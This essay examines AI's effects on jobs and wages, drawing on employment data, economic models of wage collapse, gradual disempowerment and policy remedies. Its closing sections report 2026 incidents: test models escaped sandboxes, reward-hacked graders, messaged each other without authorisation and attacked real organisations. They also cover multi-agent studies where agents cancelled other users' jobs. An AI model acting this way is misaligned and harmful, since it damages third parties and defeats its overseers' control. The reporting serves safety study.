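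Unemployment fell largely because fewer people were working or looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by about 1.04 million in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Economists mention retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons, but the official figures don't show why people left. Anyone who loses a job to AI and stops looking for another is no longer counted as unemployed.

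This could hide only a limited amount of unemployment. If all 1.04 million had stayed in the labour force and none had found work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, roughly the same as a year earlier. The number of people outside the labour force who want a job has also fallen, to 5.5 million. It would probably have risen if AI had caused many people to give up looking for work.

Judging by other figures, most people with jobs are keeping them. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years, and there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). But companies are slow to fill those vacancies, partly because they are uncertain about AI and the war with Iran, and young Americans can hardly get into the job market. AI may therefore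 be making employers hesitant to hire even before it can replace workers.

In 2025, the Yale Budget Lab looked for changes that the unemployment rate might miss. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet were spreading. If AI were eliminating whole kinds of office work, the mix should have been changing unusually fast. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who worked on the research, says it found that the labour market is still mostly intact overall. The method can't detect a translator whose pay has halved, because that person is still a translator. It is also poor at detecting changes in small groups, such as programmers in their early twenties.

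### Layoffs and young workers

Some companies say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of 170 million. Goldman also estimates that construction work for data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend. On these figures, AI may have created more American jobs than companies say they have cut because of it. But the new jobs don't help a graphic designer who can't do electrical work, and many of them will end when the building boom does.

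The layoff count relies on companies' own explanations. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at companies that said AI had let them cut software engineers, and found that every one was under financial pressure. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that business is bad. But the count could also be too low because it leaves out reduced hiring, as when a law firm that used to hire 20 graduates a year now hires five.

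The best evidence on this kind of hidden displacement comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, which cover millions of workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs AI is most able to do fell by 13% relative to the jobs it is least able to do. Among older people in the same jobs, employment held steady or grew.

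Their comparison also adjusts for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales, so the result isn't just due to companies with many programmers having a bad year. But it can't rule out causes that affected junior programmers at every firm. For example, technology companies had hired huge numbers of people after the pandemic and may have needed fewer beginners regardless of AI.

The data also end in 2025, when the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Either chatbots were already good enough to do part of a beginner's job, or AI didn't cause the whole fall. If chatbots caused most of it, the much stronger agents of 2026 should have widened the gap, so newer payroll data would be a good test.

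### Why firms are slow to use what AI can do

The most common problem is that AI is unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, at OpenAI, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. OpenAI and Google are among the companies that know most about using AI, so an ordinary insurance firm is unlikely to do better.

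An unreliable agent can take up more time than it saves. Suppose a project takes a freelancer ten hours. Checking an AI's attempt takes two hours, and if the attempt fails, the freelancer has to do the whole project. The average time is then 2 + 10 × (1 − p) hours, where p is the share of attempts that pass.

| AI's attempts that pass | Average human time per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 11.8 hours |
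| 15.8% | 10.4 hours |
| 41.3% | 7.9 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |

In this example, the best agents from October 2025 and July 2026 would have wasted the freelancer's time, while those from November 2026 would save about a fifth of it. The freelancer could do better by reusing parts of a failed attempt, or worse by overlooking a mistake.

Bad AI work can also waste the time of people who didn't ask for it. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, 40% said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague had to redo (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The organisers estimated that this costs a company with 10,000 workers $9 million a year. One organiser, BetterUp, sells coaching to employers. Respondents also may not always know whether a colleague used AI.

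Somebody also has to take responsibility for mistakes. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer will blame the company that used the agent. Narayanan argues that an agent can currently do any two of three things, but not all three: handle many kinds of task, work where mistakes are serious, and work without supervision. A bank could let a general agent draft letters under supervision, or let a simple program make payments by itself. Letting the general agent make payments by itself would be a large risk.

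AI may also speed up only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software that works for the customer. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job before AI. If AI did that third instantly, the rest would still take as long as before, so an engineer could produce at most 50% more. To gain more, a company has to change how it chooses projects, tests software and deals with customers.

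Much of what employees know about their workplace isn't written down. An experienced clerk may know that one supplier always sends its invoices late and that another gives a discount to anyone who asks. Second Thoughts lists this unwritten knowledge among Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow progress, along with privacy rules and trade secrets that keep useful information out of training data.

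Customers may prefer people to machines. Kinder expects most airport jobs to survive for at least the next five or ten years. A machine can check someone in, but after a cancelled flight, hundreds of angry passengers want to speak to a person. Airports also need people to load bags, push wheelchairs and unblock toilets.

Finally, when AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it. In the freelance example, a pass rate of 41.3% reduces the time per project from 10 hours to 7.9. If prices fell by the same proportion and clients ordered 27% more projects, freelancers would have as much work as before.

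About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Employment of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI was close to human quality at translation almost ten years ago. Jobs don't always survive like this, since people won't necessarily want ten times as many tax returns just because each one is cheaper. Pay can also fall while the number of jobs stays stable.

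These obstacles help explain why the number of people who use AI overstates how much it is used at work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think this pattern will continue. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but slowly. The technology comes first, then products that use it, then early users, and finally the slow reorganisation of firms and laws.

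The original essay predicted that most AI would develop as self-driving cars have, through slow testing in the real world, so it would never get far ahead of the economy. That would make a long automation stage very likely. But the essay also expressed doubt that AI could greatly outperform people at the tasks that matter most, so superintelligence might never follow.

In his July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. He took seriously the companies pursuing this, but argued that their success wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work. Recursive self-improvement could mean an AI that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work or, far more dramatically, one that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

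He also distinguished four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human in many respects, AI that can do most valuable work, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them guarantees the others. For example, a highly intelligent AI might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need 10 to 15 years to test it on patients.

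The employment figures support the first half of his view, since AI has improved very quickly while most jobs have changed slowly. The evidence for the second half is weaker. In July, he said AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries, but that was harder to believe after the Riemann proof in November. He can still reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that AI remains worse at work without clear right answers, as Epoch found in its test.

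His example of the cancer drug also shows why slow adoption offers limited protection. Clinical trials would delay the medical benefits of superintelligence, but not superintelligence itself. The length of the stage therefore depends heavily on Narayanan's condition. If AI research keeps accelerating inside a few companies, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests it might, the slow changes in ordinary workplaces are a poor basis for predicting when the stage will end.

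### Why adoption could speed up suddenly

Hong, Burnham and Bye instead attribute AI's small effect on jobs to the quality of its work, most of which is just below what employers need. An expert still has to find and fix the problems in a report that meets 65% of the requirements. Once AI meets all the requirements, the employer can hand over the whole task. Epoch already partly automates basic chart-making, a task Hong and colleagues removed from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

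A small improvement in an AI agent's reliability can greatly increase how often it completes a long job. Consider a job with 100 steps in which any mistake ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time and becomes useful. If many tasks depend on the same underlying ability, they could all become practical to automate within months. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which would make the change less abrupt.

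AI might also require less reorganisation than electricity did. Owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can use the same software, email and forms as the person it replaces. Second Thoughts suggests that AI could adapt itself to existing jobs in this way. It adds that a few bold firms could take customers from cautious ones, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws. The cautious firms would then have to automate or shrink, whatever they thought of the risks.

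This argument works best for tasks that employers can hand over one at a time, such as producing charts or answering routine emails, and less well where the law or the customer requires a person. A job also contains many tasks, and the employer may keep a human for the last one that AI learns to do well enough. Until it does, employees would spend more of their time on that task, and the company might need fewer of them.

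Even if firms adopt AI suddenly, unemployment might not rise suddenly. Kinder imagines a law firm that keeps its partners but hires far fewer junior lawyers, because AI does the document review and drafting. The partners become richer, and nobody loses a job. The effect appears a few years later, when there are too few experienced lawyers to become partners and many graduates who never started their careers.

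### What this means for the length of the stage

So far, AI has become very capable without displacing people on a large scale. It can help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and it speeds up research on its successors, yet unemployment is lower than it was a year ago. If AI were going to take over most ordinary work long before it approached superintelligence, more of that work would probably have changed by now, which is evidence against a long automation stage.

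The evidence is far from conclusive, because nobody knows how close AI is to superintelligence. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics but mistakes its own error for a discovery may still be a decade away, and firms could reorganise a lot of work in that time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, firms would have much less time.

Unemployment is also an imperfect measure of automation, because displaced workers may keep finding other jobs. A government that wanted to know whether the transitional stage had begun would do better to measure how much work AI completes without human correction, along with pay and the hiring of beginners. All the employment figures here are American, and the effects could be quite different in countries with more call centres or stricter employment laws.

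If adoption speeds up, the transitional stage could last longer but be harder to live through. Suppose superintelligence is six years away. If firms automate most office work in two years rather than five, people would have four years in a largely automated economy before superintelligence arrives, instead of one. But workers would lose their jobs two and a half times as fast, with less time to retrain and fewer openings per person.

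## Could mass automation do lasting harm by itself?

Even if AI took over most paid work and then stopped improving before it reached superintelligence, people could end up permanently worse off. Wages might fall below what anyone can live on, and governments and companies that no longer needed ordinary people might stop looking after them.

### How automation can raise pay and then destroy it

Automating part of a job can be good for the person who does it. In May 2026, Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). An architect who used to spend one hour in ten with clients could then take on ten times as many. The architect's pay rises if demand for buildings grows enough, but not if AI also learns to do the last 10%. By June, Amodei was warning again that lasting job loss might be "an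 intrinsic property of the technology".

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out when each effect dominates. Their model treats all work as a collection of small tasks. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. A shortage of one kind of task limits what the rest can produce, just as a building site with plenty of bricks still needs someone to lay them.

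In their simulations, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. With one unit of labour, their formulas then simplify to:

output = A ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = A × (1 − Φ)² ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

Korinek and Suh set the general level of productivity (A) at 0.5. They start with capital, such as machines and buildings, (K) at 4.6 and the share of tasks that machines can do (Φ) at 60.8%. Workers then get about 66% of national income. The table below keeps capital at 4.6 and sets the starting wage and starting output at 100 each.

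| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 23 | 100% |
| 40% | 82 | 59 | 91% |
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 83 | 119 | 46% |
| 80% | 44 | 131 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 36 | 131 | 18% |

Pay rises at first because people can leave some tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest, where labour is scarce. Later, too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, some people have to go back to work that machines can also do, where they earn no more than a machine would cost. By then, wages have fallen by 64%, even though almost a fifth of tasks still require a person. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also concludes from this model that wages may decline even if full automation never happens.

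In this example, wages peak when machines can do about 58% of tasks. The starting economy is already slightly past that point, so only more investment can keep wages rising.

### The race between automation and investment

When firms buy more machines, human labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. Korinek and Suh therefore simulated four scenarios in which capital grows as people save:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
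|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | A great deal very soon, but some hard tasks always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

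Once machines can do everything, output eventually grows by 18% a year, while wages stay at the machine level.

The speed of automation can matter as much as how far it goes. Suppose some tasks always remain too complex for machines. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if the share of human tasks shrinks by 9% a year, which halves it roughly every eight years. If the share shrinks by more than 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages fall to the machine level. A government could therefore help workers by slowing automation. In the baseline scenario, it would have to start in about year 14. This would reduce output only a little at first, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

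Other assumptions can make the outlook better or worse. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research, productivity can rise fast enough to lift wages again. A society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, and enough of these would keep labour scarce.

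The model shows how pay could collapse, but it can't predict when. Nobody knows how complex human tasks are, and the starting figure of 60.8% comes from matching workers' share of income, not from counting tasks. The model also has no unemployment and only one household, which owns all the labour and capital. That household gets richer while wages collapse because it also receives the profits, whereas in a real country many people have little to live on except their pay.

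Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about long-run wages. Once AI can do all work, he argues, a person's pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace them. Compute remains valuable, so wages stay above zero, and on average they are higher than before AGI. But they stop growing with the economy, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. His analysis covers the long run, so wages could still collapse during the transition, and some people could earn less even if the average rises.

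### Two phases of automation

Optimists and pessimists about jobs may both be right, at different times. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects automation to come in two phases. In the first, AI is better than people at some tasks, but people still have to manage it and do the rest. Some workers lose out, but most find other work, as in earlier waves of automation.

The second phase begins when AI is both independent enough that people have nothing left to do in the fields where it works well, and general enough that displaced workers have too few other fields to move into. In the first phase, a software engineer might manage a team of AI agents. In the second, a firm made up entirely of agents would sell the software, and similar firms would do the accounting and marketing jobs the engineer might have taken instead.

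Leicht's rough guess is that the phases will be perhaps five years apart, because AI is hard to train for messy work, has trouble with the physical world and may meet political resistance. A sudden advance in AI research could shorten the gap.

Leicht mainly worries that the first phase will mislead people. Jobs will be plentiful and the economy will grow, so anyone who warned of mass displacement will seem wrong just when governments most need to prepare for it. Leicht would expect American unemployment of 4% in the first phase, so it is poor evidence against a later collapse.

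Another of Korinek and Suh's examples shows how abrupt the change could be. It has ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. Wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. People who predicted their future pay from recent rises would therefore be most optimistic just before wages fell.

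### Governments that no longer need workers

Even people with enough to live on could lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep governments and markets working for them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because governments and companies need their work. The second way is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to manage without it.

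Governments need ordinary people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police, officials and judges. Taxing workers gives governments a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Soldiers and police come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. Officials and judges can use their discretion when a rule would be cruel. If AI replaced all these workers, a government would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating its citizens.

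Markets could change in a similar way. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most people can spend because they are paid to work. If their income shrinks, firms have less reason to make what these people want.

In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could lose control even if no AI seeks power and nobody plans a takeover. Companies replace their managers with AI because their competitors have, and armies adopt AI for the same reason. Companies that profit can then spend some of the money lobbying against limits. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. In the extreme one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, and they might even die out.

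In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to life in countries that depend on oil or minerals. A government that gets its money from these resources gains little by building schools, and such countries often have poor citizens and corrupt rulers. They think AI would be worse than oil. Extracting and guarding oil still takes people, and the oil eventually runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries.

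They also point out that military technology has previously changed who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then spread more evenly. Cheap autonomous drones might reverse this, because a ruler would no longer need a large human army.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that money doesn't determine how a government behaves. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that rulers like Oman's feared a revolt and spent money to prevent one. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance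 and drones could make revolts hopeless.

Most of this harm would come late in the automation stage. As long as workers earn half of national income, a government still needs them and their taxes. The argument requires something close to lasting mass unemployment, or wages so low that they hardly matter. If Karnofsky is right that AI capable of causing this could also do a scientist's job, superintelligence might arrive at about the same time.

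The army and police are an exception, because a government could automate them while most people still had jobs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. This could happen early in the stage and would be very hard to reverse.

### Votes, shares and cheaper goods

People who don't work can still vote. Pensioners in rich democracies pay less tax than workers and seldom serve in the army, yet politicians try hard to please them. Norway is also encouraging, because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil and now has a public fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

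This is a good reason to expect established democracies to do better than dictatorships. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and will want the same treatment, and a country without workers would have nobody with that reason to support people who don't work. Norway also still needs its people to run the country. Votes may protect people for decades after their labour has lost its value, but no country has tested this.

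Income from capital could replace wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation benefits anyone who owns an average share of the country's capital. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital would protect people's influence for long. They mention the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats' descendants didn't starve, though, so ownership might prevent hardship without preventing a loss of power.

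Automation should also make many things cheaper. Korinek and Suh's model already accounts for this, because they measure wages by what they can buy, and wages still collapse. Prices should fall most for things that machines can make in large quantities. A family might pay almost nothing for legal advice and entertainment and still be unable to afford a flat, because AI can't make more land in the middle of a city.

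*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose control. People who are losing influence still have some for years, and they could use it to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues plausibly expect competition between companies and between countries to make this difficult, but that doesn't make disempowerment inevitable.

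### Remedies that could work within a few years

Better data could help soonest because governments already hold payroll and tax records. The data would have to show the value of work falling before millions lost their jobs. Leicht wants official statisticians to collect more detail and AI companies to disclose how customers use their models to automate work. The figures he had seen from Anthropic left out much business use, so they made AI look more like an assistant and less like a replacement than it was.

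Unemployment figures alone could miss the harm, since everyone in Korinek and Suh's model keeps working while wages collapse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company document with the same title as Amodei's essay, recommends also tracking wages, workers' share of national income, how many people are in the labour force, and how many work less than they want to.

Wage insurance could start almost as soon. It pays people who have to take a lower-paid job some or all of the difference in salary. A clerk whose salary falls from $50,000 to $35,000 might receive up to $15,000 a year. The payment has to be large enough to persuade people to take a new job early instead of waiting for one like their old job. Wage insurance suits Leicht's first phase, when other jobs still exist. In the second phase, wages would fall almost everywhere, and wage insurance would become a basic income that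 paid the most to people who used to earn the most.

Amodei also proposes tax incentives for employers to keep their staff, and funding for training. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Retraining works only if the new job lasts, so a two-year course is wasted if AI can do the job within 18 months.

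Income support can also begin quickly. In 2020, the US government sent payments to most adults within weeks of passing a law. But a few payments during a crisis are much easier to arrange than an income that replaces most people's wages for life.

Paying to restore workers' lost income might be the easier part. In the example with fixed capital, workers' pay falls by 64% while output rises by 31%. Restoring their old pay would take about 32% of national income, which would require a 39% tax on capital owners' income. If capital then doubled, half that rate would be enough. A high tax could discourage investment, so the real cost might be greater. But the figures support the premise of Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), that growth will be easier to achieve than a fair distribution of the gains.

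Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarises the three levels of Anthropic's plan as capital accounts and wage insurance now, more generous unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and payments like a basic income, with new taxes, only if unemployment becomes unprecedented. It makes sense to keep the most expensive measures for the worst case, but if wages collapsed while people still had jobs, unemployment would never trigger the third level. The plan would work better if a sharp fall in wages or in workers' share of income could also trigger those payments.

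### Remedies that take longer

Taxes on AI profits would eventually have to replace much of the tax on wages. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. A parliament can raise an existing rate within a year or two, but a new kind of tax takes longer to design, and companies can move profits abroad. Brookings lists American proposals, including taxes on companies' use of AI and the creation of public wealth funds. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how job displacement and a larger share of income for capital would affect the US government's debt.

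Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. An agreement between the main AI countries would reduce this problem, but international tax agreements usually take many years.

Capital accounts give people shares in the economy instead of an allowance, but the accounts have to grow large enough to live on before wages collapse. At a 5% return, an income of $20,000 a year requires $400,000 of shares. Someone who started with nothing and added $5,000 a year would need 33 years to save that much. Even if returns rose to 18%, reaching that income would take almost ten years. Capital accounts are therefore a remedy only if the automation stage lasts long enough for them to grow.

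A government could shorten the wait by giving people large blocks of existing shares, but it would have to take those shares from their owners or buy them at great expense. Which shares people get also matters. Existing American accounts can hold only index funds, which follow the whole stock market. Anthropic proposes to allow stakes in AI companies too, because people could otherwise miss much of the growth.

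None of these payments restores the influence people had as workers. Kulveit and colleagues think a basic income could even make that problem worse, because citizens who depend on the government for income have to worry about offending it. Shares are safer than a basic income because governments usually find it harder to seize property than to cut a benefit, but shareholders still need courts that will protect their ownership.

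Some remedies deal with power directly. Amodei proposes banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Parliaments could pass such laws within a few years, but the laws would have to survive for decades under governments with less and less reason to respect them. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly temporary because companies and countries would gain so much by evading them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

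The most ambitious remedy is for companies to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Economists and AI researchers released a statement with this aim in July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warns that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. Korinek, an organiser on leave at Anthropic, said earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years".

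Such broad support shows that the danger is no longer a fringe concern among economists, but not that they agree about what to do. The statement is four sentences long, and The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out that it names no policies or dates. Axios (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, wants to redirect AI away from AGI, which he considers an agenda for displacing people. The largest AI companies would have to change their goal while they are spending enormous sums to reach it. Within a few years, governments could fund different research and change taxes that favour machines over workers, but changing what firms build and buy would probably take much longer.

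John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers were being urged to act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection is strong against deciding today which kinds of AI a company may build, but much weaker against collecting data or passing a law that starts paying people only if wages collapse, because such a law would cost very little if the collapse never came.

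## Are systems below superintelligence safe enough to rely on?

Wage insurance and tax reform can repair some of the harm automation does, but only while people control the AI that does the work. The optimistic case therefore requires that systems below superintelligence can't cause an irreversible catastrophe. Optimists also hope these systems will help make their successors safe. In 2026, several of these systems broke into real organisations' computers during what their developers had intended as tests.

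### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products, in *sandboxes*, which are isolated computers meant to keep a model off the internet. The models escaped and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

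*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how that program worked. This is *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The agents had also misunderstood the marking. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's version of the test required, so they gained nothing from the attack.

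One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack soon joined it. OpenAI blamed four kinds of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence with impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

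People did contain the harm. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. But containment was slow. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

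OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

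In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran parts of the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

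Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept saying that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

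The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

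None of this came close to an irreversible catastrophe, and the circumstances were unusual because the models were doing hacking exercises with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI's monitoring system, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The incidents also support Drexler's expectation that smaller failures come before larger ones.

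But the most common cause is an impossible task. Such tasks drove most of the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI saw a model run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems after a mistake had made its task impossible. Impossible tasks are common in offices, where a file may be missing, a supplier may have closed, or the only person who can approve a payment may be on holiday. A good employee reports the problem, but an agent that looks for a way around it could do real damage without malice.

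The models are also becoming more capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable in scale to the model that led the Hugging Face attack, never did. The test shows how quickly a precaution that was good enough in July can become inadequate, but it doesn't show that these models could evade a skilled security team.

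### What changes when agents are everywhere

A company can test thousands of agents for a week, but firms in an automated economy would run millions of them all year. If an agent did something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks, few tests would detect it. At that rate, agents doing 100 million tasks a day would cause about ten serious failures every day.

Agents that are individually well behaved can also be less safe as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the agents had to choose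 between safety and cost.

When teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote a program to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was about 59 percentage points lower than when one agent wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the two weakest. But when the task was to build a news recommender that balanced popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't tell how safe a team of agents will be from how the model behaves when working alone, or from the results of another team.

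Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis job, but less in the news job. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

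*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and in others one agent served everybody. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, where separate agents could send each other messages.

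| What the users shared | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the remaining setting, group bookings and food orders, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission. In group bookings, according to an AI judge, more than half of the Claude teams made at least one unfounded claim about a person. The researchers didn't check the judge's accuracy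 against human judgement.

Even copies of one model can get in each other's way, because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to divide up their requests to complete eight jobs. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents completed 5.1 jobs on average when every agent in the group saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number, which gave them a reason to choose differently.

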